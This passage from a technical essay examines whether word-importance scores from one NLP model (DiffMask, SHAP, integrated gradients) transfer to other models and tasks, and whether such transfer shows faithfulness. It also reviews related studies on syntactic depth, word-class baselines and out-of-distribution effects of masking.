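| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each attribution method scores best on the version of the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods. That seems too strong, since a method that did badly on every version would have a real problem. But the circularity is serious for DiffMask, because removing low-scored words from the same model's input mostly repeats DiffMask's training objective. Masking a second model's input avoids some of this circularity, because the interpreter never trained on that model's outputs. This is an advantage of the cross-task design, even though the scores do not describe the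 second model.

Sensible-looking scores do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they deleted the question, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. Human readers need the question and would expect it to get high scores, but low scores might often be the faithful ones for this model.

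### Four possible results

Suppose a source model classifies "a dull and boring film" as negative only because of the word "dull". An experimenter takes scores that supposedly explain this prediction, removes every word with a score of zero, and gives the remaining words to a receiving model. The scores transfer if the receiving model still classifies the text as negative.

| Scores | Faithful to the source model? | The receiving model relies on | Words left | Do the scores transfer? |
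|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for "dull", 0 for the rest | Yes | "dull" | dull | Yes |
| 1 for "dull", 0 for the rest | Yes | "boring" | dull | No |
| 0 for words on a stop-word list, 1 for the rest | No | either word | dull boring film | Yes |
| 1 for the first word, 0 for the rest | No | either word | a | No |

Faithful scores fail if the receiving model relies on "boring", just as one classifier's explanation was useless to another when each used a different half of a doubled image. The stop-word list, a fixed list of common words such as "a" and "and", succeeds even though it isn't based on any model. It is wrong as an explanation, because it gives "boring" and "film" as much credit as "dull". Yet it beats the random baseline, because removing two of the five words at random would delete the receiving model's word 40% of the time, while the list never does. So faithful and unfaithful scores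 can each succeed or fail.

Own-model masking would correct only one of these results. The faithful scores would pass regardless of what the other model relied on, but the stop-word list would also pass, because it keeps "dull". To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to remove high-scored words from the source model's input. Removing the top word under the faithful scores always changes the prediction, whereas the list gives three words the same top score, so removing one of them at random changes the prediction only a third of the time.

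### When transfer is evidence of faithfulness

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. A defender of cross-model masking can reply that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If scores unrelated to the source model would rarely transfer, a successful transfer makes it more likely that the scores describe something the source model does. Let $F$ mean that the scores are faithful and $T$ that they transfer. Bayes' rule then gives

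$$\frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(\text{not } F \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(T \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose 90% of faithful scores would transfer. If only 10% of unfaithful scores would transfer, a successful transfer multiplies the odds of faithfulness by nine. If 80% of unfaithful scores would transfer, it multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which is hardly enough to justify an experiment.

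The reply is sound, but it depends on how well unfaithful scores transfer, and a random baseline shows this only for random scores. Other unfaithful scores will often transfer if people can guess the useful words without a model, as they usually can in a short, plain sentence. They will rarely transfer if nobody would guess the useful words, as when a researcher has planted a meaningless cue in the training data of both models.

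Scores can also depend on the source model without describing its reasoning, for instance if DiffMask learns from the embeddings which words it can usually mask. One control is to take scores from a source model with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels. If these scores transfer just as well, the original success did not depend on what the source model learned about its task.

A failed transfer counts against an explanation's faithfulness only if there was good reason to expect both models to rely on the same words. That reason weakens as the tasks become less similar.

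### How this applies to the cross-task experiment

The cross-task experiment meets these conditions poorly. The two models share an architecture and an attribution method, and both were trained with the same optimiser for six passes over the data. Their tasks differ, but both involve comparing two English sentences, and a changed noun or verb often decides the answer. The two sets of scores could therefore agree for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. However, the encoders apparently did not inherit a shared preference for certain words from an earlier model, since Javorský and colleagues describe no pretraining.

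Single-sentence scoring also can't explain a model's verdict on a particular pair, however well the scores transfer, because it ignores the hypothesis. Take the premise "A man in a red coat is feeding birds". The hypothesis "The man's coat is blue" contradicts it because of "red", "The man is asleep" because of "feeding", and "The person in the coat is a woman" because of "man". If the model gets these right for the right reasons, a faithful explanation gives the top score to a different word each time. Scores that ignore the hypothesis are the same in all three cases, so they can put the right word first in at most one of them.

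This applies only if the experiment scored sentences without their partners, as the stated aim of scoring "isolated sentences" suggests. Even then, the scores might be roughly faithful to the model's average behaviour, but testing that would require pairing each sentence with many different partners and masking the source model's own input.

### Models that differ only in their starting weights

The value of a transfer test also depends on how far the same words matter in different models. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured this for pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the encoder. They trained a pair on the same data with the same settings for each of the 16 combinations of four pretrained BERT-family encoders and four datasets: financial headlines,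 single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and short biographies to classify by profession. The two classifiers in each pair gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of the texts.

Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens for each classifier on texts where the predictions matched. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 14%. They made the same comparison with an "untrained" model, which kept the first classifier's encoder but had new random weights in the layers on top. The table shows average percentages over the 16 combinations.

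| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

A similarity of 65% means that the lists share roughly four fifths of their tokens. The remaining difference is still large for two classifiers that hardly differ in their predictions. The lists agreed much less on some sentences. Both BERT classifiers judged a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" to be positive, but their top lists shared only "at" and "yarn" out of ten different tokens.

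The comparison with the untrained model is a bigger problem for transfer tests. With plain gradients, a trained classifier agrees as much with a model whose final layers are untrained as it does with its trained counterpart, so most of that agreement must come from the shared encoder or from the method. With SHAP, agreement with the untrained model is less than half as high as with the trained one. A transfer of gradient scores between two such classifiers would therefore be weak evidence of how either makes its decisions, while a transfer of SHAP scores would be stronger evidence. The cross-task experiment has no untrained source model, so it is unclear whether DiffMask behaves more like plain gradients or SHAP.

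Zafar and colleagues also found that scores for untrained models beat random scores in own-model masking. On single film-review sentences, an untrained BERT's prediction changed after 26% of the tokens were removed in order of SHAP score, compared with 49% when tokens were removed at random. A good attribution method should find the tokens that affect a model's output, even if the model is untrained. Zafar and colleagues present the result as a failure of the methods, but it is better read as a warning that beating random removal does not show that scores reflect something the model learned. Their proposal to add an untrained baseline makes sense as a check on this.

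### Different reasons or unreliable scores?

When two classifiers make the same prediction but their word-importance scores differ, either the classifiers relied on different words or the attribution method is unreliable. Zafar and colleagues mention redundancy as a possible cause, because a review may praise a film in several places and each classifier may use a different one.

The same ambiguity affects tests that change the text instead of the model. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) made small changes to 872 film-review sentences and looked for cases where the prediction stayed the same but the integrated-gradients scores shifted substantially. Misspellings had this effect in 86% of cases and synonyms in 67%. They conclude that integrated gradients is not robust to such changes. But they misspelled the word with the highest score,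 so the model may have switched to relying on other words, and faithful scores would then have to change.

Ju and colleagues make this criticism of such tests in general. A shared prediction is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because with two classes even random reasoning gives the same answer half the time. To check whether a model's reasons can change while its prediction stays the same, they needed a model whose reasons they could observe without an attribution method. They trained a model with two parts, an extractor that selects 20% of the words and a classifier that receives only those words. It reached 85.6% accuracy on film-review sentences.

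They then replaced up to 10% of the words in each sentence with synonyms, searching for changes that kept the prediction the same but changed the extractor's selection of words as much as possible. In 31.8% of the sentences, the new selection had no word in common with the old one, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With up to 20% of the words replaced, this rose to 50.5%. These percentages don't measure how often selections change this much in normal use, because the search looked for the worst cases and the extractor selects only around four words from an average sentence of about 19. Still, the results show that one model can make the same prediction on nearly the same sentence from entirely different words, so it is unsurprising that two separately trained models would differ.

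Attention patterns are more stable. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token receives in different language models, across 850 documents. Agreement averages 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.82 between models that differ only in their random seed, and 0.76 between models from different labs with different data and tokenizers. The seed comparison used longer texts, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. But Chlenski and colleagues found that one model's attention barely predicts the effect of deleting a sentence from another model's input, so this agreement doesn't show that models base their predictions on the same words.

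### One model, two tasks

The cross-task experiment changes the model and the task together. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, kept the model fixed and changed only the task. They tested five pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters on two tasks. The first was the usual next-word prediction. The second was predicting the brain activity of eight people, who were scanned while reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time. For this second task, a linear layer predicted activity at each point in the brain from the language model's internal state, while the language model's weights stayed unchanged.

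Proietti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the prediction error in each task. For each task, they took the smallest set of words that accounted for a given share of the total score. They then measured the overlap between the two sets, again as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. When the sets accounted for 10% of the score, the overlap was about 0.1 to 0.2. The overlap expected by chance is close to zero, so the tasks shared some important words, but most were different. The overlap exceeded 0.8 at the 98% threshold, but sets that large contain most of the text and must overlap.

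Next-word prediction gave more weight to syntactic features and to words at the very beginning and end of the context, while brain prediction gave more weight to meaning and to story elements such as characters and actions. At the 60% threshold, the important words covered about 28% of the semantic features in the text for brain prediction and about 13% for next-word prediction. The low overlap also appeared with two other gradient-based methods and in a second set of brain recordings, from people following stories from a radio programme.

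Noise in the scores probably explains part of the disagreement. For one model, Llama3.2-1B, the scores rose and fell with distance from the end of the text, rising for one task where they fell for the other, which lowered the overlap. This pattern disappeared with SmoothGrad, so it was not a stable property of the model. Still, two tasks that share a network with identical weights may depend on different words. The NLI and PI tasks are much more alike than next-word and brain prediction, so more overlap is likely between them. The cross-task experiment also depends mainly on which words rank near the bottom, and the small overlap at the top is weak evidence about those words.

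### Explanations across domains

Two 2026 studies compared explanations across different kinds of text. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, trained four encoders twice, once to judge the sentiment of film reviews and once to detect hate speech in tweets. They scored the words in the same 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", and calculated rank correlations between the scores. They also masked each model's own input, hiding the five highest-scored tokens in 200 texts per dataset, and measured the average change in the model's confidence. The table shows the results for SHAP.

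| Encoder | Change in confidence, film reviews | Change in confidence, hate speech | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.3% | 39.8% | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1% | 37.4% | 0.58 |
| BERT | 42.7% | 33.8% | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.64 |

The ranking of encoders by own-model masking results is the exact reverse of their ranking by how consistent their scores are. Attention weights show the same reversal, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.47. If consistency between models were a good substitute for faithfulness, the two rankings should have been similar. The two measures do agree when they are used to compare methods instead of encoders, because SHAP beats attention on both for every encoder.

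This evidence is weak. It covers only four encoders, and changes in confidence are hard to compare across models that may react differently to missing words. It is also unclear what the correlations measure. The paper defines them as agreement between SHAP and attention but reports a separate value for each method, which makes sense only if each value compares that method's rankings from two models. The neutral sentences also differ from the training texts, so they may not show which words the models use in a real review or tweet.

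Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, kept the task fixed and changed the domain. They trained sentiment classifiers on film, product and hotel reviews and on tweets, and tested each on the other three domains. RoBERTa trained on film reviews reached an F1 of 0.93 on film reviews but only 0.62 on tweets. Harkare and colleagues expected such drops to be larger where the attribution scores differed more between domains. They measured the difference by

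$$\text{drift}(S, T) = 1 - \cos\big(\overline{\mathrm{IG}}_S,\, \overline{\mathrm{IG}}_T\big)$$

where the two vectors hold the average integrated-gradients scores of the tokens in the source domain $S$ and the target domain $T$. The cosine is 1 when the vectors have the same direction, so identical patterns give a drift of 0.

Drift did not predict the drop in performance. Across the 12 pairs of domains, the correlation was 0.21 with a separate model for each domain, 0.007 with one model applied to both, and 0.04 with one model and only the words that occur in both domains. With 12 pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

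Harkare and colleagues explain the last of these results by the kind of words that two domains share. These are mostly general sentiment words, such as "great" and "terrible", whose scores are stable everywhere. A comparison of shared words therefore leaves out the domain-specific words that cause trouble. A cross-model masking test could have a similar problem. It may succeed because both models rely on obvious words, while the source model's peculiar habits, which a faithful explanation ought to reveal, have no effect on the receiving model's accuracy.

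One way to detect such habits is to compare borrowed scores with the receiving model's own. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) does this for training examples instead of input words. It estimates how much each example contributes to harmful behaviour in a model trained on bad advice, then tests the scores by removing the highest-scored examples before training. Scores from other models were useful, even across model families, but a model's own scores generally worked best. Transfer between two models could also work better in one direction than in the other.

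## Syntactic patterns in the scores, and whether a word-class rule would do as well

The cross-task experiment did not settle whether a rule that removes function words first would do as well as the scores. That depends partly on how closely the scores follow grammar, which Javorský and colleagues studied on sentences from the SNLI validation set.

### Word classes and dependency trees

A part of speech is a grammatical class of words. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are content words, which carry most of a sentence's meaning. Function words mostly show how the content words fit together. They include determiners ("the"), prepositions ("in"), conjunctions ("and") and auxiliary verbs ("is" in "is feeding"). Linguists usually count pronouns as function words too.

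A dependency tree links the words of a sentence. One word, usually the main verb, is the root, and every other word is the child of exactly one parent. Each link has a label, such as subject or object. The root has depth 1, its children have depth 2, and so on. "A man in a red coat is feeding the birds" has four levels:

| Depth | Words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | feeding | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | man, is, birds | 2 of 3 |
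| 3 | A, coat, the | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | in, a, red | 1 of 3 |

This tree follows Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme that links content words directly to each other. Function words are leaves, meaning they have no children. Here "coat" is a child of "man" and the parent of "in", although other schemes make "in" the parent of "coat".

### The patterns in both models

For both models, nouns, proper nouns, pronouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had the highest average scores. Determiners, particles, conjunctions and prepositions scored lower on average. This fits the requirement that content words outrank function words, except that pronouns scored like content words.

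Scores also fell with depth. Javorský and colleagues left out punctuation and averaged the scores of all other tokens at each level:

| Depth | NLI scores | PI scores | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 9,424 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 27,330 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 26,331 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 7,183 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1,816 |

Nearly all of the decline in the NLI scores occurs in the first three levels. The rank correlation between score and depth was −0.31 for NLI and −0.24 for PI, so depth accounts for only about 10% and 6% of the variation in ranks. Within each level, the standard deviation was between 0.30 and 0.39, much larger than most differences between levels.

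For each kind of link, Javorský and colleagues also subtracted the parent's score from the child's, so a negative number means the child scored lower. The table shows some of the averages.

| Child's relation to its parent | NLI | PI | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula ("is" in "Bill is honest") | −0.74 | −0.74 | 1,623 |
| Preposition or other case marker | −0.55 | −0.54 | 7,651 |
| Auxiliary verb | −0.51 | −0.67 | 4,622 |
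| Determiner | −0.45 | −0.55 | 14,801 |
| Punctuation | −0.53 | +0.24 | 8,148 |
| Subject | −0.22 | +0.06 | 9,323 |
| Adjective before a noun | +0.11 | −0.01 | 2,974 |
| Object | +0.25 | +0.12 | 4,377 |

The two models rank the relations similarly. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.73, while its rounded averages give 0.64 for all nineteen relations and 0.87 without punctuation. Function words explain only part of this agreement, because the correlation is still about 0.60 among the twelve relations that mostly link content words, though twelve are too few for a precise estimate. For example, objects tend to score higher than their verbs in both models.

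Subjects score lower than their verbs in the NLI model but slightly higher in the PI model. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and many begin with "a man" or "a woman", so the subject may often be the least distinctive content word.

The disagreement on punctuation is larger. Javorský and colleagues attribute it to the paraphrase data, where some items contain two sentences and count as paraphrases only if the other item also has two. Unfamiliar text could also contribute, since the PI model learned mostly from questions but here its interpreter scored captions. In the sample question about coincidence and luck, the same interpreter gave the question mark a low score.

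Whatever the cause, the high punctuation scores probably affected the masking test. A full stop is normally a child of the root, and roots average 0.64 in the PI model, so full stops in SNLI should average close to 0.9. If tokens are removed from the NLI model's input in order of PI score, lowest first, the full stop will be among the last removed. When 90% of a ten-token sentence is removed, the one remaining token may well be a full stop. This could help explain why PI scores beat random removal by only 3.2 points at that level.

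### Depth or word class?

Javorský and colleagues conclude that a word's semantic importance is related to its syntactic position. But Universal Dependencies puts function words at the ends of branches, so average scores would fall with depth even if only word class mattered. Suppose every content word in the sentence about the man and the birds scores 0.6 and every function word scores 0. The averages for the four depth levels are then 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20, which is close to the NLI pattern.

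An alternative scheme, surface-syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes auxiliaries and prepositions the parents of content words. In the same sentence, "is" becomes the root, "man" and "feeding" are its children, and "coat" is a child of "in". The same invented scores now average 0, 0.60, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30 over five levels, so the steady decline disappears. Javorský and colleagues mention this scheme in a footnote but prefer function words as leaves because this better matches their view of how importance flows through a sentence. That choice is reasonable, but it means the result depends partly on how the trees are drawn.

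The published averages suggest that word class explains most of the depth effect. When relations are weighted by how often they occur, function words score an average of 0.50 below their parents in the NLI model and 0.58 below in the PI model. For the twelve other relations, the average difference between child and parent is +0.01 for NLI and +0.03 for PI. If scores also fell with depth among content words, the children in these relations should score lower than their parents. This is only a rough check, because a parent with several children counts several times and some subjects are pronouns.

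A proper test would measure the effect of depth among content words only, or compare words of the same class at different depths, such as nouns that are objects and nouns inside prepositional phrases. A regression could also include both word class and depth. Repeating the analysis with surface-syntactic trees would show how much the result depends on the annotation.

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) scored the input words of translation models with integrated gradients, then used a decision tree to predict the scores from word class, depth and fertility (the number of words in the translation that correspond to an input word). Depth accounted for 2% to 3.5% of the tree's explanatory power in three language pairs, and word class and fertility accounted for the rest. Although the study used translation models and a different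 attribution method, its results fit the suspicion that depth adds little once word class is known.

*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) does find an effect of grammatical role. It measures how much a sentence's representation changes when one word is removed, and compares the same word in different roles. The five words whose scores depended most on role all had large effects as subjects or roots and small effects as the second item in a pair joined by "and". Since the word stays the same, word class can't explain the difference. But these five words are the extreme cases, so they show that role can matter but not how much it usually does.

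*Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) compares the content words in artificial sentences, with the same number of possible words for each position. BERT's representation of the whole sentence reflects the verb more than any other content word. The verb is always the root of the syntax tree in these sentences, so either its word class or its position in the tree could explain the effect.

### Word classes in newer models

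Recent studies of other models find similar broad patterns. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) studied models that average token vectors into one sentence vector, as both cross-task models do. They split the token vectors into 64 components and calculated how much each component contributed to the sentence vector. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed far less. The grammatical relations that contributed most were roots, subjects and objects.

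These are totals for each class, so nouns could lead partly because they are common. The result for roots is harder to explain by frequency, since a sentence has only one root. But the root is nearly always a content word, so this comparison has the same problem as the depth averages.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares average scores by word class in three language models. Function words score near the bottom in all three, with prepositions lowest. Content words vary much more, and adverbs and numerals score almost as low as function words. A rule that divides words into two groups would miss most of this variation.

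### The same word class in different tasks

Results from tasks less alike than NLI and PI show that no word class is unimportant everywhere.

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to two BERT models. In the sentiment model, DiffMask could discard determiners, punctuation and pronouns completely but tended to keep adjectives and nouns. In the question-answering model, it dropped conjunctions and prepositions almost immediately but kept punctuation longest, usually beyond the 17th of 24 layers. They explain that punctuation indicates sentence boundaries, which help the model find an answer but not judge sentiment. Proper nouns also stayed long, and nouns and proper nouns together make up 84% of the answers in the dataset. The attribution method is the same for both models, so the contrast probably comes mainly from the task, although the question-answering model is also larger.

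Even for one task, the pattern depends on the language. He and colleagues compared each word class's share of the total attribution with its share of the words. A positive number in the table means that the class's share of the attribution was larger than its share of the words.

| Word class | Chinese to English | English to French | English to Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +6.3% | +4.1% | −8.0% |
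| Verbs | −3.0% | −10.3% | −3.2% |
| Prepositions | −8.9% | +10.0% | +17.1% |
| Punctuation | −4.4% | −9.0% | +25.5% |
| All content words | +2.8% | −0.9% | −6.8% |

Nouns gain most in translation from Chinese to English, and prepositions gain most from English to French. From English to Japanese, prepositions gain a lot and punctuation gains even more. He et al. suspect that punctuation helps the model rearrange the sentence into Japanese word order. A rule that deletes prepositions and punctuation first would be a poor choice for the English-to-Japanese model.

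In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) studied a task that depends entirely on grammar. An LSTM language model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The keys on the table", and must prefer "are" to "is". Hao used LRP to divide the difference between the two verbs' raw scores among the earlier words. A model that has learned subject-verb agreement should rely on "keys" and not on "table".

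Hao tested ten types of sentence and recorded how often the subject had the largest score, ignoring signs. In simple sentences, the model was always right, and the subject had the largest score in 65% of cases. In sentences such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh", accuracy fell to 69% and the subject had the largest score in only 16% of cases. Across the ten types, the correlation between accuracy and how often the subject had the largest score was 0.65, just large enough to distinguish from chance with so few points. Hao concludes that the model mostly matches verbs with their subjects, except in sentences like the one about the officers.

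The word "the" often scored about as high as the noun after it, or higher, even though it is the same for singular and plural. Its score tended to have the opposite sign from the noun's and to cancel part of it. "The" adds little to the meaning of a sentence, but it can still affect the prediction, because a capitalised "The" usually begins a sentence and so often introduces its subject. When Hao put everything in lower case, accuracy fell from 84% to 65% on sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb.

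### Would removing function words first do as well?

Javorský and colleagues report that function words and punctuation, not including pronouns, make up about 48% of all tokens in the SNLI sentences. A simple rule that removes these first could therefore delete nearly half of an average sentence before reaching a content word. The largest gaps between score-based and random removal occur when 50% of tokens are removed, so the rule covers almost the whole range over which the gap grows.

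He and colleagues compared two simple rules with integrated gradients in an own-model test. They disrupted up to five words in each sentence, starting with the most important, and measured the fall in translation quality by BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. In Chinese-to-English translation, choosing content words at random or choosing words by frequency did only slightly more damage than choosing any words at random. Integrated gradients did far more damage, lowering BLEU by over 4 points more than random choice after five words.

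This is the best direct evidence that attribution scores can beat word-class rules, but it is weaker evidence about the cross-task result than it seems. About 58% of the Chinese words were content words, so random choice already picked them that often. The content-word rule also could not tell which content words mattered most, and a test that starts with the highest-ranked words depends on that distinction. Javorský and colleagues started with the lowest-ranked words, where a rule only has to recognise words that the model can do without. The frequency rule was also odd, because it skipped the 50 most common words and treated the next most common as important, although rarer words usually carry more information.

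In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) ran the closest available test for natural language inference. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and then removed whole word classes from the test sentences. Accuracy on the intact test set was 83.7%.

| Removed from the test set | Share of tokens | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3% | 1.0 |
| Pronouns | 6% | 1.8 |
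| Determiners | 10% | 4.4 |
| Adverbs | 5% | 11.3 |
| Verbs | 18% | 9.8 |
| Nouns | 25% | 13.9 |
| All except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 44% | 11.9 |

The last row is a word-class rule. At the same removal rate, the cross-task NLI model would lose about 6 points with PI scores and about 18 with random removal, if accuracy changes evenly between the measured rates. The rule's loss is roughly midway between the two. This comparison is only suggestive, because Talman and colleagues used a different model and test set and did not include random removal. BERT might have lost much more or much less than 18 points if the same number of words had been removed at random.

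Removing function words also lowers accuracy. Per word removed, accuracy falls almost as much for determiners as for nouns and verbs. It falls far more for adverbs than for any other class, probably because the tagger counts "not" as an adverb, and negation often signals a contradiction. A rule that kept nouns, verbs and adjectives but dropped adverbs lowered accuracy by 21.8 points instead of 11.9.

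In a follow-up, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), Talman and colleagues included the Quora paraphrase data. When they trained and tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, without determiners, it lost only 0.1 points on paraphrases and 1.9 on MultiNLI. Without nouns it lost 7.2 and 10.4 points, and without conjunctions or without pronouns it lost less than one point on either task. The function words that can be removed with little loss are therefore much the same for both tasks, at least when the model is trained on text that lacks them. Two interpreters that learned only to give these words low scores would produce scores that transfer between the tasks.

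### Simple rules and large language models

Work on shortening prompts has not settled whether a word-class rule would do as well as learned scores. In *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Chokshi (2026) applied fixed rules to 1,242 prompts for GPT-4o-mini. Removing common function words shortened the prompts by 29.6%, and the new answers scored 0.913 for similarity in meaning to the original answers. The most aggressive combination of rules removed 40.3% and scored 0.876. These scores don't measure whether the answers were still correct, and Chokshi did not compare the rules with random removal or learned scores.

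Raiyan and colleagues motivate their method partly by the low value of articles and auxiliary verbs, but they do not compare it with a rule that deletes those words.

Simple rules can also reduce accuracy. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting common function words and punctuation consistently made several language models less accurate, especially on long texts. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" made the answers worse. Both words belong to the same class, so any rule that treats them alike will either keep "the" needlessly or remove "a" and make the answers worse.

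Successful pruning need not depend on word class. *DiffuMask* (2026) trains a model to prune prompts, and in a small sample, the words it removes are split among word classes in almost the same proportions as the words in the original text. DiffMask, a different method despite the similar name, does favour content words in its scores.

### A fair comparison

A word-class baseline for the cross-task experiment would have to remove exactly as many tokens as the score-based method does. Ordinary lists of function words include "not", so Chokshi's version, which leaves negations and question words in the input, would be a better baseline. Once the function words are gone, the rule needs an order for removing content words, and the simplest is to start with the most common.

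Choosing the remaining content words at random would understate how well the word-class rule can do. Suppose two nearly identical questions each have five content words, and the procedure keeps one from each. A random choice keeps the same word in both only one time in five, whereas a rule that keeps the rarest word nearly always does. Keeping the same word in both questions can help with paraphrase identification even if that word is not especially important.

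Another useful control would remove the same number of words from each word class as masking by the NLI scores does, but pick the individual words at random. If the scores lead to removing two determiners, a preposition and a noun from a question, the control would remove two random determiners, a random preposition and a random noun. Any advantage of the scores over this control must come from the choice of words within classes.

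With 30% of both questions removed, the PI model reached 82.6% accuracy when NLI scores chose the words to remove and 70.0% when the words were removed at random. If a word-class rule also reached about 82%, nearly all of the gap would come from treating function words as expendable. The scores would still be of some interest, because the interpreters learned this without grammatical labels. But the transfer would no longer be evidence that the models share anything more specific, and anyone who wanted to shorten sentences could use the rule instead.

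If the rule instead reached only 75%, the other 7.6 points would show that the NLI scores contain information about particular words that a model for another task can use. That would support the view that importance is partly a property of the text. It would also make the transfer somewhat better evidence of faithfulness, because a stop-word list could not account for all of it.

The word-class rule could also do better than the scores. This seems most likely when PI scores are used to mask the NLI model's input, because masking by those scores keeps full stops, while the rule would remove them early. Such a result would be evidence against the PI scores as a measure of meaning, but they could still be a good explanation of the PI model, which may rely on punctuation.

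A good word-class rule could plausibly match the scores when up to about half of the tokens are removed. Removing more means choosing among content words, so separating them from function words would not be enough. The NLI scores still beat random removal by 12 points when 90% of the tokens are removed, and a rule based on word frequency might close part of that gap.

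## Whether predictions on masked text are valid evidence

Every accuracy figure in the cross-task experiment comes from a model processing sentences unlike those it was trained on, as would any figure for a word-class rule in the same test. The PI model was trained on complete questions, but in the test it receives fragments such as "I learn play guitar quickly", or worse. If its answer changes, the cause may be the loss of information it needed, but it may also be the odd form of the sentence, which the model was never trained to handle. This is the out-of-distribution objection to masking tests.

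An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. A classifier has to output a class for any input, even an empty one, and it may give the same class to almost any text with most of its words missing. If that class happens to match the original answer, the test counts a success even though the remaining words didn't affect the prediction.

### Equal accuracy, opposite reactions to masking

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how much two similar classifiers can differ in this respect. For BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, they ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients. Starting with the highest-ranked word, they replaced one word at a time with a token for unknown words until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens replaced by that point, so it is high when a few replacements are enough. A text whose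 prediction never changes counts as if it had needed every token replaced. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Prediction never changed, BERT | 35.0 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
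| Prediction never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa detect toxic Wikipedia comments almost equally well, yet masking never changed BERT's prediction for 9% of comments and RoBERTa's for 86%.

A simple explanation, which Crothers and colleagues do not give, is that the models may classify a completely masked comment differently. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are not toxic. If BERT classifies a blank comment as toxic, every harmless comment must change class at some point, and only the toxic ones, about 9%, can keep theirs throughout. If RoBERTa classifies it as harmless, the harmless comments can keep their class. The averages fit this explanation. RoBERTa's prediction changed for 14% of comments, after an average of about 16% of the tokens had been masked, as one would expect if masking a few insults made a toxic comment look harmless. BERT's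 predictions changed after an average of about 67%. A blank comment has no correct label, so neither classification would be a mistake.

Masking more words can also make a classifier more confident again. In one example, a classifier based on either BERT or RoBERTa gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" was left.

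Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations before and after masking to check whether masked texts are unusual for the models. In every dataset, the average representation moved away from that of the original texts. In the film reviews, which average 12 tokens, masking just two important words produced representations far from those of normal reviews. They infer that this shift causes the erratic predictions. This is plausible, but distance alone doesn't prove it, since removing the main evidence from a review should also change its representation.

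### Ranking models and ranking words

Crothers and colleagues mainly object to using masking scores to rank models. An earlier study had suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT because it scored lower. They reject that reasoning and propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead. Their results with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered texts to the training data, support this objection. On unaltered Civil Comments, BERT's fidelity rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the method used to alter the training texts. The choice of method is unlikely to have made BERT's reasons that much easier or harder to explain.

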